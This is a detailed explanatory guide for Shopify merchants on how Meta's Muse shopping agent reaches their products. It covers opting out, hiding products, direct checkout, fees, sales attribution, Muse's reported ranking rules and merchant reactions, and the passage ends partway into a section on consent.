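Products that a store has synced through the older "Facebook and Instagram by Meta" channel most likely stay available to Meta after the owner turns off Catalog access, because that channel is a separate connection. Monocle likewise says that AI services in general can still discover products through feeds a merchant has already shared for advertising. This point holds regardless of how the Catalog controls worked in the spring.

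Muse is less certain to recommend products from the older feed, but a seller who wants to be out of Muse should switch off both routes.

The older channel has its own product list. A 2024 version of Shopify's *Publishing products on Facebook and Instagram by Meta* gives the path as Settings > Apps and sales channels > Facebook > Open sales channel > View products, though the labels may have changed since.

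A large shop can remove many products from a sales channel at once. In September 2026, Shrutika_Lokhande asked in *Clarification on Product Filtering in Shopify Google & YouTube Channel* how to control which products reach Google. According to the reply, merchants can set product availability separately for each sales channel. They can filter products by collection, vendor, type or tag, then include or exclude the results in bulk. The answer concerned Google's channel, but the same method should work for Meta's older one.

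Shoppable ads depend on this route, so a shop that gets half its customers from Instagram ads would be closing off a proven source of sales to avoid an uncertain one. Such a shop would probably do better to turn off Catalog access and direct checkout, keep the ads, and accept that Muse may still have the product data.

### The limits of opting out

**Shopify Catalog itself has no opt-out.** Turning off Meta's access leaves the products in it. Shopify's *About Catalogs* also describes a smaller "Storefront Catalog" for each store, which AI agents can query at the store's web address without an API key, the password that software normally needs for such access. The Meta control covers Shopify Catalog and may not close the Storefront Catalog.

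According to Bily, Shopify can take up to seven days to stop sharing a store's data with a channel through the Catalog. A seller who is about to announce a confidential product, or who has just lost the right to use a photograph, would need to change the setting at least a week before the sharing has to stop. The change doesn't take back data Meta has already received.

**The Shop app has its own product and checkout settings.** It also has a public website where stores have pages. A store operator warned on Shopify's developer forum (*Shop App defaults to SEO crawlable*) that Shopify had opened these pages to search engines by default. Shopify provides a switch for this, which the operator turned off while waiting for advice. Another user objected to the lack of warning, much as merchants later did about Muse.

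**Crawlers can still read the store's website.** A merchant can ask them not to in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, but a crawler can ignore the request. Koss's *How to allow AI Bots to crawl your Shopify product pages* explains how to allow AI crawlers by editing this file in the theme's code, under Online Store and then Themes. A merchant can edit the same file to exclude them. A rule that is too broad will also exclude Google's crawlers, which would harm most small shops far more than a listing in Muse would.

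*Shopify Moves AI Agent Knowledge Base Into Merchant Admin* (Southern, 2026) reports that Shopify publishes a shop's policies and contact details, which are separate from its product data, to AI agents by default through its Knowledge Base. An owner who runs the shop from home may want to check which address and phone number appear there, whatever their Meta settings are.

**Muse can still visit the store.** According to the instruction file that Rijo describes, Muse checks at most three stores on the open web for each request, so the shoe could still turn up without the Catalog, though that is probably less likely. If the shopper wants it, Muse can pay on the store's own website with Link, which Stripe says more than a million businesses accept, or a single-use card.

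Shopify has since made purchases by other agents easier too. McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, reports that a change on 28 September lets AI agents inside a shopper's browser change the delivery address at a Shopify checkout, apply a discount code and place the order once the shopper agrees. Merchants did not have to turn this on, and Shopify's documentation describes no way to turn it off. Merchants also have no setting that limits checkout to humans. Muse runs its browser in Meta's cloud, so it might not use these tools.

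### Hiding one product

Shopify has no simple switch for merchants who want to keep only a few products out of Muse. The two usual methods hide a product from every AI channel, not just Meta's, and both also affect ordinary shoppers.

One way to hide a product is to give it the status "Unlisted". Shopify's *Unlisted product status* recommends this for private sales, warranties and free gifts, which a shop may not want people to find by browsing. The other way is to use a metafield called seo.hidden. A metafield is an extra data field attached to a product. A forum thread, *Hide a product from SEO and from the Shopify frontend search*, explains how to create it under Settings and Metafields, with "seo" as the namespace, "hidden" as the key and "Integer" as the type. The merchant then sets the value to 1 for each product they want to hide.

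| Where a shopper or agent might look | Unlisted product | Product with seo.hidden set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify Catalog | Hidden | Ineligible under Shopify's rules |
| Google and other search engines | Hidden | Hidden |
| The store's own search | Hidden | Hidden |
| The store's collection pages and recommendations | Hidden | Still visible |
| A direct link to the product | Works | Works |

When a product is hidden from search engines, Shopify uses a tag to ask search engines not to index its page, so the page may still appear in results until the search engine next visits. Domaine's *Shopify unlisted product status*, an agency's guide, adds that unlisted products also disappear from other sales channels, including Shop and Shopify's system for selling in person. If a product has both settings, the unlisted status takes priority. Shops that use another company's search app should test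 it, because it may still show unlisted products.

Neither method would be worth using for our $75 shoe, because both would make it harder for customers to find in the store. If the shoe were unlisted, it would disappear from the store's "running shoes" page, and customers could buy it only if someone sent them the link. With seo.hidden, it would stay on that page but would not appear in the store's search results.

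In *Understanding the seo.hidden logic*, Delio complained about this side effect. Delio wanted some products to appear on the store's website but not in the Shop app, and said the available settings required "huge customizations" to do this. The person who replied confirmed that Shopify had no separate control, and suggested removing the product from the Shop sales channel if possible.

A developer who supports several merchants made a broader complaint in *Shopify Catalog / Everything In The Shop App Change is really hurting us*. Their clients had products that needed a page on the website but did not belong in any AI channel, such as wholesale items or goods sold only in a physical shop. The developer asked for an "exclude from catalog" field, which would solve the problem. Shopify already lets merchants keep a whole store's Catalog data from Meta, so it is hard to see why they should not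 be able to do the same for one product.

Removing a product's shipping options isn't a reliable way to make it ineligible, because the same developer had seen products without a shipping zone appear in the Shop app anyway. Merchants also can't blank out a listing on the "Channel mapping" page, because Shopify goes back to the default source if the chosen field is empty.

### The error with bundle products

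In late May 2026, the managed setting stopped some merchants from saving or activating bundles, which are sets of items sold together. *productUpdate fails for bundle products when store has agentic storefronts enabled*, a post on Shopify's developer forum by the maker of a bundle app, describes the problem. The app published each bundle only to the merchant's online store, but Shopify still rejected the changes with a message that Microsoft Copilot "does not support bundle products".

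The merchants had not asked to sell the bundle through Copilot. Shopify's system appeared to be checking the product against Copilot, which the managed setting had added as a channel, and rejecting the whole update because Copilot could not accept the bundle. The error appeared in the admin and when apps tried to make the change. App makers in the thread argued that Shopify should have left the bundle out of Copilot instead of blocking the update.

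Alan_G, replying for Shopify, agreed that an ordinary save should not fail for this reason. Merchants could avoid the error by turning off direct checkout for Copilot or managing the channel manually, but this meant losing Copilot's checkout for every product in the store to fix a problem with bundles. After Shopify's first fix, a developer named Anton still saw the error daily, but later reported that it had not appeared for about ten days, so Shopify seems to have fixed it.

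The thread predates the Meta channel, but direct checkout with Meta does not support bundles either. If a similar message ever appears that mentions Meta, the first thing to try is turning off Meta's direct checkout. A merchant who sees an unexplained error on a bundle should check the Agentic page before paying someone to repair the bundle app.

### An example: ChatGPT but not Meta

Suppose our shoe seller likes the visitors from ChatGPT but does not want to deal with Meta. The seller has the managed setting on and once connected the store to Facebook for an advertising campaign that has since ended.

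On Monday morning, before changing anything, the seller asks both ChatGPT and Muse for the shoe, giving its full name and the store's name, and saves the answers for comparison. Muse launched only in the United States, so a seller elsewhere may need to ask a friend there to run the test.

The seller then opens Sales channels and Agentic, takes a screenshot, and turns off "Allow Shopify to manage for me". For ChatGPT, the seller leaves Shopify Catalog access on. OpenAI says that ChatGPT users pay on the merchant's own store, so the seller doesn't need to worry about checkout. OpenAI's support staff cannot change a merchant's Shopify settings, so problems with this step go to Shopify.

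The seller turns off both Shopify Catalog access and direct checkout for Meta, declines automatic enrolment in future channels, then checks that Copilot and Google's channels are set as intended. After reloading the page to confirm the changes were saved, the seller takes a second screenshot and writes down the time.

The old Facebook connection remains. The seller opens the "Facebook and Instagram by Meta" channel, finds the shoe still in its product list and excludes the store's products from the channel. This has no drawback while the seller isn't running ads. If the seller starts advertising on Instagram again, they will have to add the products back.

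The seller returns the following Tuesday, once the full seven days have passed. The Agentic page should still show ChatGPT with Catalog access and Meta without it. The seller then asks Monday's two questions again.

If ChatGPT still finds the shoe and Muse no longer does, the change has probably worked. If the shoe appeared in Muse under its exact name on Monday, its absence now is reasonable evidence, but not proof, because AI services can give different answers to the same question.

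If Muse still finds the shoe, the seller should look at how Muse offers to sell it. A link to the store's website suggests that Muse found the public page, which the Meta settings cannot prevent. Checkout inside the chat suggests that the shoe is still in Meta's catalog, since the instruction file Rijo describes limits this option to catalog items. In that case, the seller should check the old Facebook channel again and, if the shoe is no longer there, send Shopify both screenshots and ask why Meta still has the product.

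## Completing and counting a sale through Muse

If the shopper in Ohio buys our seller's $75 shoe, the purchase can happen inside Muse or on the store's website. Where it happens affects what the seller can offer at checkout and how much of the sale they can see.

### The two paths

In direct checkout, the shopper picks a size in the conversation, Muse shows the total, and the order goes through once the shopper approves it. In a referral, the shopper follows a link from Muse to the store and pays there.

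| | Direct checkout in Muse | Referral to the store's website |
|---|---|---|
| Seller of record | The merchant | The merchant |
| Where the shopper pays | In the conversation | At the store's own checkout |
| What takes the payment | Shopify's checkout, which Meta can restyle | The store's usual checkout |
| What the merchant can see before the order | The start of the checkout | The visit and the pages the shopper opens |
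| What the merchant sees afterwards | An order in the admin under Meta's name | An order in the admin, which counts towards Meta's sales if Shopify recognises the referral |
| Who packs the order and handles returns | The merchant | The merchant |

Muse can also pay on the store's own website, with Link or a single-use card. Stripe says that with Link, the shopper approves the total in the chat and Muse never receives the underlying payment details. A purchase with the single-use card probably looks like any other card payment to the merchant, so Shopify may not credit some of Muse's purchases to Meta.

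Meta advertises purchase protection for shoppers who pay with Link. On Link's help page, PPC Land found an insurance scheme with limits in pounds, including £1,000 for refunds, and a notice that the feature was unavailable in the reader's region. It is therefore unclear how much cover American shoppers have. If the shoe doesn't fit the customer, they will probably ask our seller for a refund.

### The status of Shop Pay

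Shop Pay is only a payment method, so a store can have direct checkout with Meta turned on before Shop Pay works in Muse.

The September announcements conflict on whether Shop Pay was ready at launch. It was probably not generally available, since Kitson still described it as upcoming on 1 October. But Shopify and Meta could both have been right if Shop Pay worked for a small group first. Albu noted that the companies had not said when it would reach "all Muse users", which would fit a gradual release.

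No public source clearly confirms that Shop Pay was live in Muse in November or early December. Insider Monkey's *Shop Pay Inclusion in Meta’s Muse AI Agent Reinforces AI Growth Thesis* covers a third-quarter investor letter from the investment firm RiverPark Advisors. The headline presents the inclusion as a fact, but Shopify and Meta announced the deal that quarter, so "inclusion" may refer only to the agreement.

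People were buying through Muse by then. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* that Muse placed 53% of all orders by AI shopping agents between 22 and 28 November. The figure comes from Forter, a fraud-prevention company that tracks completed orders across its merchant customers. But Muse could have placed those orders with Link, and Forter's customers are not all Shopify stores.

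A merchant can get a better answer by asking a friend in the United States to buy something cheap from the store in Muse, then checking the payment method on the order. Until Shop Pay works for most users, a store with direct checkout on may receive few orders through it, even if shoppers like its products. A merchant who leaves direct checkout on should assume that Shop Pay could start working without further action from them.

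### What direct checkout cannot sell

Faisal reports that by October, Meta was counting Muse users in Canada as well as the United States. At launch, Shopify let only US customers use direct checkout with Meta. Unless Shopify has relaxed that rule, a shopper in Toronto who finds the shoe in Muse has to pay for it on the store's website.

Most products that Shopify excludes from direct checkout need more than a size and a price. A coffee subscription needs permission to charge the customer again next month, an engraved bracelet needs the customer's wording, and a wholesale order may depend on a price the shop agreed with one buyer.

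The exclusion of bundles has frustrated at least one merchant. In *Variant Bundles or Combined Listing Inclusion in Agentic Commerce?*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, ChrisBradley wrote that the business used many bundles and could not use the Meta feature. The merchant wanted Shopify to let channels take the combined product and send the bundle back as an order. A Shopify employee replied that other merchants had asked for this too, but could not say whether or when it would happen. ChrisBradley answered that if new features keep leaving bundles out, Shopify may end up with a bundling tool that nobody can use. For now, a shop that mostly sells gift sets will probably gain little from direct checkout.

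### Store features that may not carry over

Shopify lets merchants customize their checkout in many ways, but a shopper in Muse may not see all of those changes. Shopify's Supplemental Terms allow a channel to restyle the checkout to match its own interface, overriding the store's branding. The shopper also may not see custom delivery options, some payment methods, or blocks that apps add to the checkout page, such as a gift message field.

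Two other items on Shopify's list affect later sales. The marketing opt-in is the box that lets a store email the customer offers. Abandoned checkouts are records of shoppers who started to pay and stopped, which many stores use to send reminders. A shop that earns most of its profit from repeat customers could sell a shoe in Muse and lose its usual chance to bring the buyer back.

Some features carry over, at least in other channels. Zectox found that, under Shopify's April documentation, discount codes and a merchant's "functions" still worked in the built-in checkouts of AI channels. Functions are small programs that adjust shipping options, calculate discounts or reject orders that break a rule. The wording on shipping in the Supplemental Terms is more cautious, probably because the terms have to cover every channel. A merchant who relies on a function, for example to refuse orders for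 more than five pairs, should test it with a real order in Muse.

### Fees and taxes

At launch, merchants who sold through direct checkout with Meta paid standard payment processing fees and no extra selling fee. Aimerce, a software vendor, describes the same arrangement for the AI channels that came before Muse.

Shopify can change this under section 6 of the Supplemental Terms, which allows it to charge a fee on transactions that result from a store's participation in Agentic Storefronts. The merchant agrees to pay whatever fee the admin lists for each channel. The clause is not limited to direct checkout, so Shopify could in principle charge for a sale that began in Muse and ended on the store's website.

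If Shopify charged the 4% that OpenAI reportedly once took on purchases inside ChatGPT, the fee on our $75 shoe would be $3. If the customer returned the shoe, Shopify would refund the $3 and any tax on it but keep the transaction fee for Shopify Payments, its payment-processing service.

Faisal reports that Meta also plans to take a small fee from the purchases and bookings that Muse completes. It is unclear whether the merchant would pay the fee, or whether it would apply to orders from Shopify stores.

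Shopify can collect and pay sales tax on orders from AI channels, but the Supplemental Terms do not require it to. If tax goes uncollected because the merchant entered incorrect information, Shopify can recover it from the merchant, along with penalties and interest. An owner whose customers have all been local should check the store's tax settings before orders from other states arrive through Muse.

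### How Shopify counts the orders

Many shops measure sales with browser pixels, small pieces of code that run when a web page loads and report what the visitor does. A shopper who buys inside Muse never loads the store's pages, so the code doesn't run. Purva says neither Google Analytics nor a merchant's custom pixels will record a direct checkout with Meta. Aimerce describes the same problem with Google's and Microsoft's built-in checkouts, so this is a general drawback of selling inside AI services.

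Shopify's replacement is a server-to-server event, a message that one computer system sends directly to another without going through the shopper's browser. The checkout sends one when it starts and one when it completes. A merchant can see that someone began to buy the shoe and whether they finished, but not which other shoes they considered. A merchant who pays for a marketing dashboard should ask the supplier whether the dashboard receives these events.

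The Agentic page in the admin shows sales, orders, visits to the online store, and the store's conversion rate (the share of visits that end in an order) for each AI channel. Bily notes that these reports are not yet available for "headless" stores, which use Shopify behind a separately built website. The sales figure combines referrals and direct checkout, and Shopify does not show how much came from each.

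### A worked example

The figures here are invented. In one month, our seller's store gets 600 visits from Meta, and 15 of them end in an order. Another 25 shoppers buy the shoe inside Muse. Each buyer pays $75 for one pair.

| | Visits to the store | Orders | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 600 | 15 | $1,125 |
| Inside Muse | 0 | 25 | $1,875 |
| Total for Meta | 600 | 40 | $3,000 |

The website's conversion rate is 15 orders divided by 600 visits, or 2.5%. Dividing all 40 orders by the 600 visits gives 6.7%, which is misleading because 25 of the buyers never visited the website. If the store's other visitors convert at 3%, visitors from Meta are slightly less likely to buy. A seller using the 6.7% figure might instead conclude that they are more than twice as likely to buy, and might pay for advertising to attract more of them.

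Google Analytics would instead understate the channel's value by more than half, because it would miss the $1,875 of sales made inside Muse.

The seller can estimate the split from Shopify's own report. If the conversion rate counts only website orders, as its name suggests, then 2.5% of 600 visits gives 15 orders, and the other 25 must have come from direct checkout. For a larger store with 60,000 visits, rounding the rate to one decimal place could put the estimate off by as many as 30 orders.

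The conversion rate can also rise while sales fall. Suppose the seller turns off direct checkout the next month, and Muse sends the same number of buyers, 25, to the website instead, where ten of them leave without buying. The store now has 625 visits and 30 orders, so its conversion rate has almost doubled to 4.8%, but it has sold ten fewer pairs of shoes.

Even the order count needs checking against the payments the store has received. Bily gives an invented example in which Shopify reports 14 orders from a channel, but one is a test and another was cancelled, which leaves 12.

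### Whether the sales are additional

A sale is additional if the merchant would not have made it without Muse, and the count of 40 orders in the example does not measure how many were additional. Some of the buyers may have seen the shoe on Instagram and asked Muse for it by name. Others may be regular customers who would have ordered on the website that week anyway. Shopify's total can also be too low, because a shopper who discovers the shoe in Muse may buy it a few days later by typing in the store's address, and Shopify would then have no obvious reason to credit Meta.

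The seller could turn Meta off for a month and see whether the store's total orders fall, but in a small shop, chance can easily hide the effect. Suppose the store normally gets 400 orders a month, including the 40 from Meta. If customers order independently, two ordinary months will typically differ by about 28 orders (the square root of 400 + 400) by chance alone. Even if the store would not have received any of the 40 orders without Meta, a single month's test might not show it. The seller would also need to wait seven days after turning Meta off before starting the test month, because Shopify can take that long to stop sharing the data.

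The share of new customers is easier evidence to collect. If 35 of the 40 buyers have ordered from the store before, Muse has probably changed where they shop more than whether they shop. If 35 are new, the evidence that Muse added sales is stronger, though some might have found the store through a search engine anyway. Bily also recommends checking contribution margin, the money left from a sale after subtracting the costs of that sale. If the seller keeps $20 on each pair and only ten of the 40 sales are additional, Muse has earned the store $200 that month, far less than the $3,000 in Shopify's report.

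Shopify's company-wide results do not settle the matter either. Rijo (2026) reports in *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* that orders from AI searches in the third quarter were 3.3 times those of a year earlier, from a base that Shopify described as small but did not quantify. Total sales across Shopify stores grew by 30% in each of the first three quarters of 2026, after adjusting for exchange rates, with no visible lift from AI channels. These channels may be too small to affect a total of $119 billion, and Muse was available for only the last three weeks of that period.

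The Black Friday figures are more recent, but they don't show how many of the purchases would have happened anyway. According to Faisal, orders by AI agents that week averaged $229, compared with roughly $100 for direct purchases. The difference may come from the kinds of things people ask agents to buy, so our seller can't assume that someone who wants a $75 shoe will spend more because Muse found it.

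## Which products Muse shows

Enrolment makes a merchant's products eligible to appear in Muse, but it doesn't guarantee that shoppers will see them, because Meta controls what Muse recommends.

Meta has published little about how Muse selects the products it shows. Relevant Audience's *Meta launches Muse, an AI agent that books, fills forms and buys*, an agency's reading of the launch post, notes that Meta named no way for a business to gain preference in Muse or pay for better placement. Most of what merchants know comes from Profound, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands.

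### Sixty candidates for six places

Rijo summarises a study of Muse that Profound published on 2 October 2026. Profound sent Muse 50 shopping requests from one account, all in one retail category. Muse searched what Rijo calls Meta's catalog and browsed the open web. The table shows a typical request.

| | Catalog search | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Products found | About 60, from 30 merchants | 4, from 2 merchants (3 sites visited) |
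| Products among the six shown | 2 | 4 |
| Share of finds that Muse showed | About 1 in 30 | Nearly all |

The last row is a rough calculation from the typical values, but the gap is very large. The catalog supplied about 95% of the candidates in the median case but only a third of the products shoppers saw. Jennifer Zou, an economist at Profound, suggested that Muse takes so many candidates from the catalog because the catalog is cheaper to search.

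Profound describes the sample as small and exploratory. Another category, such as running shoes, or another person's account could give a different split. The study also covered an agent called Instinct, which Rijo attributes to Meta, but MBI Deep Dives' *First Impression of Muse*, by someone who had tried both agents, identifies Instinct as a startup's product. Instinct's results are therefore not evidence about Muse.

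If the pattern holds, leaving the Catalog would affect small shops more than famous ones. Muse might still visit the site of a well-known shoe brand that cut off Meta's access, but it probably would not visit our seller's store, which would then lose most of its chance of appearing in answers to general requests.

Meta could also start giving the catalog more weight. Profound's *ChatGPT 5.6 has transformed Shopping mode* reports such a change at OpenAI, where retrieval from product feeds grew about 6.5-fold and overtook web search as a source of recommendations.

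### The instructions reported by Profound

Profound says it obtained a file of shopping instructions from Muse on 25 September. According to Rijo, the file tells Muse to save the shopper money and to handle a request roughly like this:

1. Search the catalog and browse the web at the same time, unless the shopper wants only Facebook Marketplace listings. By default, the browser checks at most three merchant sites and returns at most ten products.
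2. Discard products that do not match the request, do not look high quality, or cost far more or less than is normal for their type.
3. Rank the remaining products, with a preference for well-known sellers and for brands and retailers that sell directly over resellers.
4. Make sure the top five products come from well-known merchants or websites and match the request.

The price rule probably does not affect a $75 running shoe. But if a new brand launches a shoe at $25 to attract attention, Muse could remove it for being too cheap. A merchant planning a deep discount cannot see the lowest price in Muse's normal range.

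The top-five rule is a bigger problem for our seller. If Muse shows six products and gives five of the places to well-known merchants, all other stores compete for the sixth. Muse may apply the rule less strictly than this, since well-known merchants will have few matches for some requests, and Rijo notes that smaller brands still appear lower down.

It is unclear what makes a merchant "well-known". The adviser Mark Neely adds in *Meta Muse shortlist rules compress discovery* (2026) that the reporting does not explain how Muse chooses its three sites, and that a brand never learns it was left out at that stage.

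The file's rules are better for a small brand when shoppers already know its name. If someone asks for a particular brand or retailer, the catalog search puts that brand's own store first and other sellers below it. Our seller could benefit from this, but a person who asks for the store by name might well have bought the shoe on its website anyway. If the seller stocks another company's shoes and a shopper asks for that brand, the other company's store comes first.

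Large retailers can also limit which of their products Muse can choose from. Manic (2026), in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, reports that Walmart does this, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks the products. A brand that sells both through Walmart and on Shopify is therefore subject to two rankings it cannot inspect.

All of these rules come from one document, and Profound warns that Meta may have changed it since September. Profound's study gives the rules some support, because Muse typically visited three sites, the maximum in the document. But Profound is also the source of the document, so the two pieces of evidence aren't independent.

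Shopify describes AI shopping as better for small brands than the file suggests. Archie Abrams, its vice-president of product, told a former colleague in Indig (2026), *Special episode*, that independent brands show up much better than traditional ones in AI tools. He was talking about AI tools in general, so Muse could be an exception. Shopify also has far more data on its own stores than on brands that sell elsewhere, which makes the comparison hard to check.

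Indig also quotes a figure from Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein: 74% of purchases attributed to AI in the third quarter came from outside Shopify's 100 largest product categories. This suggests that AI services help people find unusual kinds of products, though the figure would be more informative with the same share for purchases not attributed to AI. It also doesn't show that the sellers were unknown. A shop that makes left-handed pottery tools may have better prospects in Muse than one that sells running shoes and competes with dozens of famous brands.

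### Does "Meta's catalog" include Shopify's?

The catalog Profound's researchers examined most likely included Shopify's data, since products that reach Meta through Shopify Catalog can qualify for direct checkout, which the instruction file limits to items in Meta's catalog. If it did not, their numbers would not apply to a store whose only connection to Meta is Shopify Catalog.

Indig writes that Shopify can see the searches when Muse uses Shopify's Catalog, which suggests that Muse queries Shopify directly instead of relying only on a copy held by Meta.

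None of this shows how many of the 30 merchants on a typical request were Shopify stores, so the odds for a Shopify product could be better or worse than 1 in 30.

### Why one test is not enough

AI recommendations vary a great deal from one attempt to the next, so a seller who asks Muse for "running shoes under $80" and does not see their shoe cannot tell from that one search whether enrolment has worked.

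Profound's *How does personal context change LLM responses?*, published on 29 October, measured this with Muse Spark, a Meta AI model, and a version of ChatGPT. The company invented seven users, each with a file of memories like those Muse keeps, and an eighth with none. It ran 14 requests for consumer electronics ten times per user on each model, producing 2,240 answers. When the same user repeated a request, the recommendation lists overlapped by about 42% in ChatGPT and 18% in Muse Spark. The overlap roughly halved when Profound compared a user who had relevant memories with the one who had none.

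The test covered the model without the Muse agent's full shopping process, so the agent may be more consistent. Still, the result is a reason to repeat any test. Suppose the shoe is always a candidate and each answer independently has a 1-in-30 chance of showing it. If the seller asked ten times, there would be a 71% chance of never seeing it. An exact-name search, like the one in the opt-out example, is a better check.

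Results also differ between AI services. *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (Manic, 2026) describes a test in which three versions of Anthropic's Claude chose from the same 20 Shopify products 1,980 times. The models never agreed on the top product.

Research by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and The Prompting Company found more agreement. According to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026), when one agent chose a product, at least one other agent chose it too 73% of the time. This is a much looser measure than agreement on a winner, so the findings do not conflict. A shop that does well in ChatGPT has some reason to expect to do well in other agents, but would still need to check Muse separately.

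### What a small store can improve

Our seller can edit the product page to make the shoe easier to match to a specific request, although this won't make the store better known. Shopify's *Optimizing your products for AI platforms* lists the details that AI services may consider, including the title, description, images, product type, vendor, collections, tags, barcode and the names of options such as size or width. Shopify also recommends completing the store's policies so that an agent can answer questions about returns.

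Specific product information matters because shoppers' personal details change the recommendations. In several runs of Profound's October test, memories of a user's exercise routine and earlier searches led to completely different fitness trackers. Andreessen Horowitz likewise found that agents overlap on broad requests and diverge more when a customer has particular needs. Our seller competes with every large brand when a shopper asks for "running shoes under $80". It has fewer rivals when the request is for a wide shoe for gravel paths, but Muse can match the shoe to that request only if the listing mentions the width and the surface.

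The product page still matters if the shopper comes to the store to pay. Abrams told Indig that visitors from AI services tend to know more and to land directly on the product's page. Abrams recommends better photographs and videos, which a chat conveys less well. For our seller, that page may also be the only chance to explain who makes the shoe.

### The shopper count and Muse's reach

Manic's October column on default enrolment also discusses what "the shopper count" means. Its summary gives no number or source for the phrase, so merchants can't assume it means the number of buyers. Large figures in such coverage may refer to people who have installed an app or stored a payment card.

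A large number of Muse users can produce few orders for a store, as an invented example shows. Suppose Muse has 10 million users and 5% of them ask it for a product this month. If 1% of those 500,000 shoppers want running shoes, there are 5,000 relevant requests. A shoe that is a candidate for every request and has a 1-in-30 chance of being shown each time appears in about 167 answers. If 3% of the shoppers who see it buy it, the store gets five orders.

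Surveys also suggest that fewer people will buy through Muse than use it. In the week of the launch, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. But people do not always act as they tell pollsters they will. Forter's Black Friday data shows that some were buying through Muse by November, although Muse's share of agents' orders does not show how many orders there were.

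Meta has also launched Muse in the United Kingdom, according to The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026). Shopify's eligibility rules make the launch more useful to an American or Canadian store that already ships to Britain than to a British shop that sells only within Britain.

### Shopify's conversion figures

Finkelstein told investors on 3 November that searches powered by Shopify Catalog convert at twice the rate of general AI search, according to Indig. He did not explain how Shopify measured this, which AI services it compared, or whether purchases completed inside a chat counted as conversions.

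Catalog data could plausibly help because its prices and stock levels are more current than those scraped from web pages, so shoppers should get fewer surprises at checkout. But people who use an AI service's shopping features may also be closer to buying than people who ask it a general question. If so, some of the difference comes from the shoppers, and switching on Catalog access would not double our seller's sales. A fair test would compare similar shoppers looking at the same products with and without Catalog data.

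Shopify also says that visits from AI services converted at a rate 80% higher than visits from unpaid search results between April and June 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Shopify says AI-referred sessions convert 80% better*). With the same advantage, a store that converts 2.5% of its search visitors would convert 4.5% of its AI visitors. If it had 20 AI visitors a month, it would average less than one order a month from them.

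Shopify also said that AI channels drove nearly twice as many orders from new buyers as other channels did. This presumably means the share of orders, since AI channels still account for few orders overall. The figure is encouraging for a shop that wants new customers, but the data ends more than two months before Muse launched.

Multiplying the two conversion figures to predict a 3.6-fold improvement would be a mistake, because the 80% figure covers AI visits in general and probably already includes many that began with a Catalog search.

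Growth in AI orders also slowed between the first and third quarters, probably partly because the previous year's total, used as the baseline, was no longer so small. PYMNTS's *Shopify Revenue Jumps 32% as Agent-Driven Commerce Surges* (2026) emphasised the growth, while Rijo called the orders "still a trickle" next to Shopify's total sales. Rijo's description is more useful for a small store deciding how much time to spend on Muse this winter.

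## How merchants and commentators reacted

Most of the public reaction to the Meta default has come from people who write about online shops, advise them or sell them software. Merchants themselves have said very little publicly. The clearest example is ChrisBradley, the forum user whose business sells bundles, who complained about being kept out of direct checkout with Meta. One merchant can't speak for the rest, and owners who are content or haven't noticed the new channel have no reason to post about it. The public comments therefore don't show whether merchants in general are angry about Muse.

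### What merchants said about earlier defaults

Merchants have complained more about other things that Shopify switched on for them. The closest parallel to the Meta case is a change that opened stores' pages on the Shop app's website to search engines. In the thread *Shop App defaults to SEO crawlable*, the worry was that a search engine might treat Shop's copy of a product page as more authoritative than the store's own. One user wrote that if Shopify hadn't told merchants beforehand, this was "an insane thing to add" and turn on. A post in the thread linked to Shopify's announcement, published that same day, and store owners got equally short notice about Meta.

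The other forum complaints were about practical problems, such as bundles that would not save and products that merchants could not keep out of AI channels without hiding them from ordinary shoppers. The people who posted them wanted better controls and were not arguing against AI shopping in general.

Most comment on the 24 March enrolment, which put many stores into ChatGPT, came from newsletters and podcasts for merchants. The Stack's *Your products just went live on ChatGPT* (2026) told readers on 1 April that their products were on sale through AI services "whether you knew about it or not". A podcast episode, *Your Shopify Store Is Already Inside ChatGPT*, says much the same and adds that shoppers referred by AI convert at a 31% higher rate than others. In June the newsletter ShopOps weekly cited the default enrolment as a reason for merchants to write better product descriptions. *Agentic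 Commerce for Shopify* (Hutt, 2026) likewise tells founders that AI shopping mostly requires tidying their product data, and that they can ignore custom-built agents for 18 months.

This advice explains how to benefit from a default that Shopify had already imposed. It is useful to an owner who wants the sales, but it doesn't show whether merchants would have agreed if Shopify had asked them first.

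### What commentators said about Meta

Slobodan Manic's column of 2 October has the most direct headline, *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel*. In the summary, Manic attributes the sharing with Meta on launch day to "one default setting" and promises to explain what auto-enrolment, direct checkout and the shopper count "really mean". The headline is accurate for stores that have left the managed setting on, but not for those that have declined future channels or don't meet the eligibility rules.

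Slobodan Manic, a conversion specialist who helps websites turn visitors into buyers, had raised the question of consent before Muse launched. An episode of his podcast, *No Hacks with Slobodan Manic*, covers a change on 5 August, when Shopify opened a second way into every store, built for AI agents. The episode description includes the line "No merchant asked". For the episode, Manic opened three unrelated stores and found that two of them, a shoe company and a cookie company, now gave agents exactly the same message.

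TIC's en la Web had made a longer argument on 10 September, two days after the launch. Its unnamed writer has watched online selling move from a shop's own site to marketplaces, then to price comparison sites, Google Shopping feeds and now AI conversations, and argues that each move looked like an opportunity but took a little more control away from the shop. TIC's en la Web objects in particular to Shopify's assurance that merchants need no extra setup. It says they have nothing to set up because Shopify has already done it for them, and that Meta, which gets millions of products overnight, benefits most.

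The same commentary concedes that Muse may suit a shop with clean product data, reliable stock and someone to monitor the orders. It recommends that owners check which fields Shopify sends, switch off anything they don't want to share until they understand the process, and compare the cost per order, including returns and customer support, with that of other channels.

Ehsan (2026), writing for investors in *Shopify Merchants Could Get AI Orders Without Shoppers Visiting Their Websites*, said that Shopify's position between Meta and the shopper could bring a windfall or slowly erode merchants' power, depending on undisclosed terms. The software vendor Hasmord was more favourable in *Your Digital Assistant Can Shop Now* (2026), arguing that an assistant still needs a structured catalogue and a checkout that buyers trust, and that both stay with the merchant.

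### Consent

The objection on consent is easy to state: Shopify gave Meta a store's products without first asking the owner about Meta.

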